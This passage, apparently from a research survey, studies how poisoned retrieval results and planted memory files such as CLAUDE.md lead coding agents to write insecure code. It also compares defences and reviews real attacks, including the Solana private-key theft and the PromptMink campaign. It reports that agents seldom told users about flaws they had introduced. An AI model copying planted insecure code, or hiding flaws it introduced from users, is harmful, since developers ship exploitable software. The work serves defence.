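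In the results for CodePoisonRAG, Code Llama's code contains the chosen flaw 93% of the time when it is written from a poisoned example and 29% of the time without poison. For a rough estimate, suppose the model writes one draft from a poisoned example and two from sound ones, which are flawed at the 29% rate. If the drafts were independent, at least two of the three would be flawed about 47% of the time, so a majority vote would roughly halve the attack's success. All three would be flawed only about 8% of the time, so it would be better to treat any difference between the drafts' safety checks as a warning than to take a vote.

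Real results would be worse than this, because a model tends to omit the same checks from each draft. The sources must also be independent, because copies of one insecure example would match, whether honest developers or an attacker had spread them. And the system would have to recognise which differences matter for security, since two secure programs can do the same job in very different ways.

Comparing sources is easier when the output is a short answer, as it is in most research on general retrieval defences. In the broadest comparison of these defences, a 2025 benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on question answering and concluded that the existing defences did not protect reliably. They did not test code generation, so the same defences might perform differently there, but the results give little reason to expect a general-purpose defence to be enough.

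### Revising the code afterwards

The model can also write the program first and then fix it. Shi and Zhang compared RESCUE with two systems that do this. Codexity runs a static analyser on the program and asks the model to repair whatever the analyser reports, up to three times. In INDICT, AI critics use outside tools to assess the program's security and usefulness, and the model revises the program in response. The table shows the change in percentage points on CodeGuard+, compared with the same six models working alone.

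| Method | Secure programs | Working programs | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codexity | +6 | −7 | −2 |
| INDICT | +16 | −44 | −23 |
| RESCUE | +9 | −3 | +6 |

Revision made more programs secure but broke others. INDICT improved security the most, but a program that does nothing can also pass a security check. Both revision methods did worse than no defence on the measure that matters to developers.

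These tests did not involve poisoning. Revision could have an advantage against poisoning, because a second model can review the program without the poisoned example in its prompt. Before reading the code, it could, for instance, list the checks the request calls for. A static analyser is less promising against missing checks, because the model has nothing to repair if the analyser finds no flaw.

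The material used for revision can also come from a site where anyone can post. SOSecure finds and repairs flaws using security discussions on Stack Overflow, so an attacker who posted false security advice there might be able to influence the repair as well as the original code. *SEEK*, by Gadey and colleagues, cites a comparison on CyberSecEval in which the detector flagged 34% of SOSecure's programs and 21% of CodeGuarder's.

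## How far do the experiments describe assistants in use today?

The main tests of planted vulnerable code, by Lin and colleagues and by Gadey and colleagues, used GPT-4o and small open models, which are much less capable than the models in current assistants. Nobody appears to have repeated either attack on a leading 2026 model, using a poisoned index and an agent that chooses its own searches. A few recent tests are similar enough to suggest what would happen.

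### Current agents copy flaws from a project's code

The C and C++ experiment by Sun and colleagues is the closest to how assistants are used today. They took 20 places in five real projects where programmers had once made a memory error, removed the code there, and asked agents to write it again. Each project had similar code elsewhere, and the researchers prepared one copy in which that code was secure and one in which it was not. The agents had to explore the project to find the similar code themselves. The experiment did not test deliberate poisoning, but Sun and colleagues note that poisoning would exploit the same mechanism.

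GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. Across the five agents, the gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points. Sun and colleagues counted code that didn't build as a failure, so not all of the gap is due to vulnerabilities.

These tasks probably overstate what an outside attacker could achieve. The researchers chose places where a mistake was easy to make, and the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the work. In the insecure copies, flawed examples also outnumbered or replaced the sound ones, whereas an attacker who plants a single entry has to compete with whatever sound code is already there.

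The effect was much smaller on 96 web application tasks, where the agents didn't need the existing code. Insecure applications in neighbouring folders lowered the share of working, secure programs by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no neighbours. The effect of poisoned retrieval probably falls between the two results. The planted function isn't part of the developer's project, but the search returns it because it does the requested job, whereas the neighbouring applications did other jobs.

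The size of the gap between secure and insecure projects also depended on the developer's instructions. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the project's structure and style, as developers often do, the gap in the C and C++ tasks grew to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in the secure projects but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones.

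When asked to review the vulnerable code they had just written, three of the agents identified the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. The agents seldom mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about 12% of its vulnerable programs and GPT-6 Astra about none. So a more capable model won't necessarily resist a poisoned example, even if it could explain what is wrong with the code.

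### Written advice had no clear effect

A second recent test did involve deliberate poisoning, but with advice instead of code. Coding agents load certain project files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, at the start of every session and treat them as guidance. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) planted files that presented leaving out safety checks as good engineering. They gave 36 C and C++ tasks to Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 and to OpenCode, another coding agent, running two open models.

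With a planted file, the share of secure programs changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. In 30 of the 204 pairs of programs written with and without a planted file, only one of the two programs was secure. The secure program was the one written with the file in 15 of those pairs and the one written without it in the other 15, which looks like ordinary variation between runs.

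This is weak evidence of safety, because each agent did each task only once. Santos de Moura and colleagues calculate that a change of fewer than six tasks, or about 17 percentage points, could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues measured increases of 16 to 19 percentage points with one aimed entry, so this test could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The two recent experiments fit the earlier result from CodePoisonRAG, in which altered code accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect and false safety comments added little. Models seem to imitate insecure code more readily than they follow advice to write it, but the tasks and agents differed too much to be sure.

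Results on one model may not predict results on another. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a different threat, in which an agent runs malicious code hidden in a repository. They found that the attack's success across 12 models depended more on the model than on the software around it. A company that wants to know its exposure would have to test the model it uses.

### Larger indexes, whole projects and agents that search

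**A larger index** mostly helps the defender, but only for common tasks. A product may index millions of entries, while the experiments indexed about 12,000. The poison's chance of being retrieved depends on how many of those entries match the request about as well as it does. Suppose 12 secure functions match equally well and the prompt has room for three examples. The poisoned entry then has a 3 in 13 chance of being included, or 23%. If a larger index holds 120 such functions, the chance falls to 3 in 121, or 2.5%. For a newly released library, even a large index may contain no competing entries. The attack in *PoisonedRAG* also worked in a collection of millions of texts, so size alone is not enough protection. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the poisoned function competed with its own repaired version, which a real index often lacks.

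**Whole projects** can help either the defender or the attacker. Tests on single functions miss any protection from the surrounding code, such as a web framework that makes text safe before displaying it. A project also contains its own examples, which help against an outside attacker by competing with examples from elsewhere. However, the agent has to rely on the project's code, which helps an attacker who can already change it.

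**An agent that chooses its own searches** gives the poison more chances to appear. If each search had a 5% chance of returning a poisoned entry (an invented figure), and the searches were independent, an agent that made 20 of them would have a 64% chance of retrieving at least one poisoned entry. But it would also retrieve more secure code, and it might notice the difference.

There is some evidence that exploring a repository helps an agent resist attacks. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports that, in tests of Codex with GPT-5.4, attacks hidden in repositories succeeded less often when the developer's request was vague, because the agent explored more and came across the poisoned files. But those attacks relied on the agent running malicious files, which are much easier to recognise as an attack than an ordinary function with a missing check. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested also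 explored but still copied the flaws.

Running tests and revising code probably helps the attacker, unless the tests cover security. An agent keeps repairing a program until its tests pass, so fewer poisoned programs get thrown away for not working. If no test tries a malicious input, nothing in this testing and repair removes the flaw. A separate security review before the agent finishes would help the defender, since the agents found most of their own flaws when asked. However, every program in that part of the experiment was vulnerable, so the results don't show how often the agents would raise false alarms.

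### When the judges disagree

Most of the attack success rates rest on a language model's verdicts. Gadey and colleagues had two models judge the same programs by Qwen 3.5 9B:

| Judge | Attack success without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 68 of 85 (0.80) | 34 of 85 (0.40) | 34 programs |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 85 of 85 (1.00) | 52 of 85 (0.61) | 33 programs |

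The judges' verdicts differed on at least 17 programs in the first column and 18 in the second, but they gave almost the same fall in the success rate. The effect of the defence is therefore better established than the success rate itself. Gadey and colleagues preferred GLM-5.1 because it is larger and gave more conservative verdicts. But a conservative judge can miss real flaws, and the researchers don't report having people settle the disputed cases.

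Errors by a judge can also make an attack look weaker than it is. If v is the true share of vulnerable programs, r the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of sound programs it wrongly flags, the measured rate is:

measured = r × v + f × (1 − v) = f + (r − f) × v

The measured difference between two conditions is therefore the true difference multiplied by r − f. For the judge that Lin and colleagues used, r − f was about 0.6, so the 19-point rise they measured for CodeLlama could reflect a true rise of about 32 points. This assumes the judge made the same kinds of error with and without poison, which it may not have, since it had an extra flaw to look for when the prompt contained poison.

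### What running an exploit adds

An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. For path traversal, Sun and colleagues placed a marker file outside the folder that users were allowed to reach and sent requests that tried to access it. The program counted as vulnerable only if it returned the marker or wrote outside the folder. The same test on a generated `downloadLogFile` would show whether leaving out `securityCheck` made the program exploitable. If the program handled the path safely somewhere else, the attack would fail, but a judge that read only one function might miss that safeguard.

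For the C and C++ tasks, the researchers ran each program on an input that had crashed the original faulty code. They first confirmed that the input still crashed the old code in both copies of the project and no longer crashed the repaired code. This showed that their edits elsewhere had neither caused nor hidden the error.

A successful exploit proves that the flaw is real and that the program runs well enough to reach it. A failed exploit doesn't prove that the program is safe, because a different input might have worked or the program might contain other flaws. Exploit tests therefore tend to undercount vulnerabilities, while a language model judging the code can overcount or undercount them.

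Santos de Moura and colleagues also used crashing inputs, along with each project's own tests. In research on attacks on retrieved or shared code, XOXO's developers ran security tests on the output for a small set of tasks. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Gadey and colleagues report running such tests, which would be difficult for functions that can't run without the rest of their project.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

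There is no publicly confirmed case in which someone planted an ordinary-looking insecure function and an assistant copied its flaw into a real product. Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because the result would look like any other mistake. The evidence is stronger for packages and online services that an attacker controls:

| Kind of evidence | Insecure code | Attacker's package or service |
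|---|---|---|
| Real attack | None confirmed | Fake Solana service, 2024 |
| Demonstration on a working assistant | Copilot (XOXO); ChatChat (HACKODE) | Copilot, Cursor and Yuanbao (ImportSnare); agents that installed packages named in llms.txt |
| Laboratory | Lin and colleagues; Gadey and colleagues | ImportSnare's main tests |

The Solana case is the closest to a confirmed attack. In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT to help write a bot for promoting tokens. The code it gave him sent his private key, which controlled his wallet, to a website posing as a service for Solana, a blockchain. Within 30 minutes, someone had emptied the wallet, taking $2,500. This is the trader's own account, supported by a screenshot he posted.

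News reports disagreed about the cause. The heise online article *ChatGPT* blamed poisoned training data. But an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* points out that the screenshot included a list of sources, so ChatGPT had apparently searched the web. The fraudulent site's domain was only two months old, which also makes training data an unlikely source. ChatGPT therefore seems to have retrieved a planted page, although the scammer may have made the page to catch people rather than assistants.

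The harm was also easier to see than a missing check. According to heise online, a comment in the code marked the data to be sent, and the private key went on the next line. Someone who knew that a private key should never leave their own machine could have stopped there.

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes what seems to be the same operation on a larger scale. The attacker promoted a fake service called SolanaApis through tutorials, forum questions and answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories under convincing fake accounts. Netcraft, which sells protection against such scams, found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into public projects. Some of the projects showed signs of being built with AI tools such as Cursor, but that doesn't establish whether the assistant or the developer found the code.

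A case from February 2026 is more doubtful. Pezo reports in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* that a change to a cryptocurrency trading program added a package that steals secrets and listed Claude Opus as co-author. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs linked the malware, PromptMink, to a North Korean group. Anyone can type a co-author line, and even a real one doesn't show what Claude had read or why it chose the package. The security company Panther found that a campaign using PromptMink packages faked the authorship of changes to make its repositories look trustworthy. Those repositories were trading bots offered as bait, so the program in Pezo's report may not have belonged to an innocent developer.

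According to Notebookcheck, the criminals behind the TrapDoor packages also planted `CLAUDE.md` files and similar files for Cursor in other people's repositories. This confirms that attackers are trying to reach coding assistants through the files they read, but not that any assistant wrote harmful code as a result.
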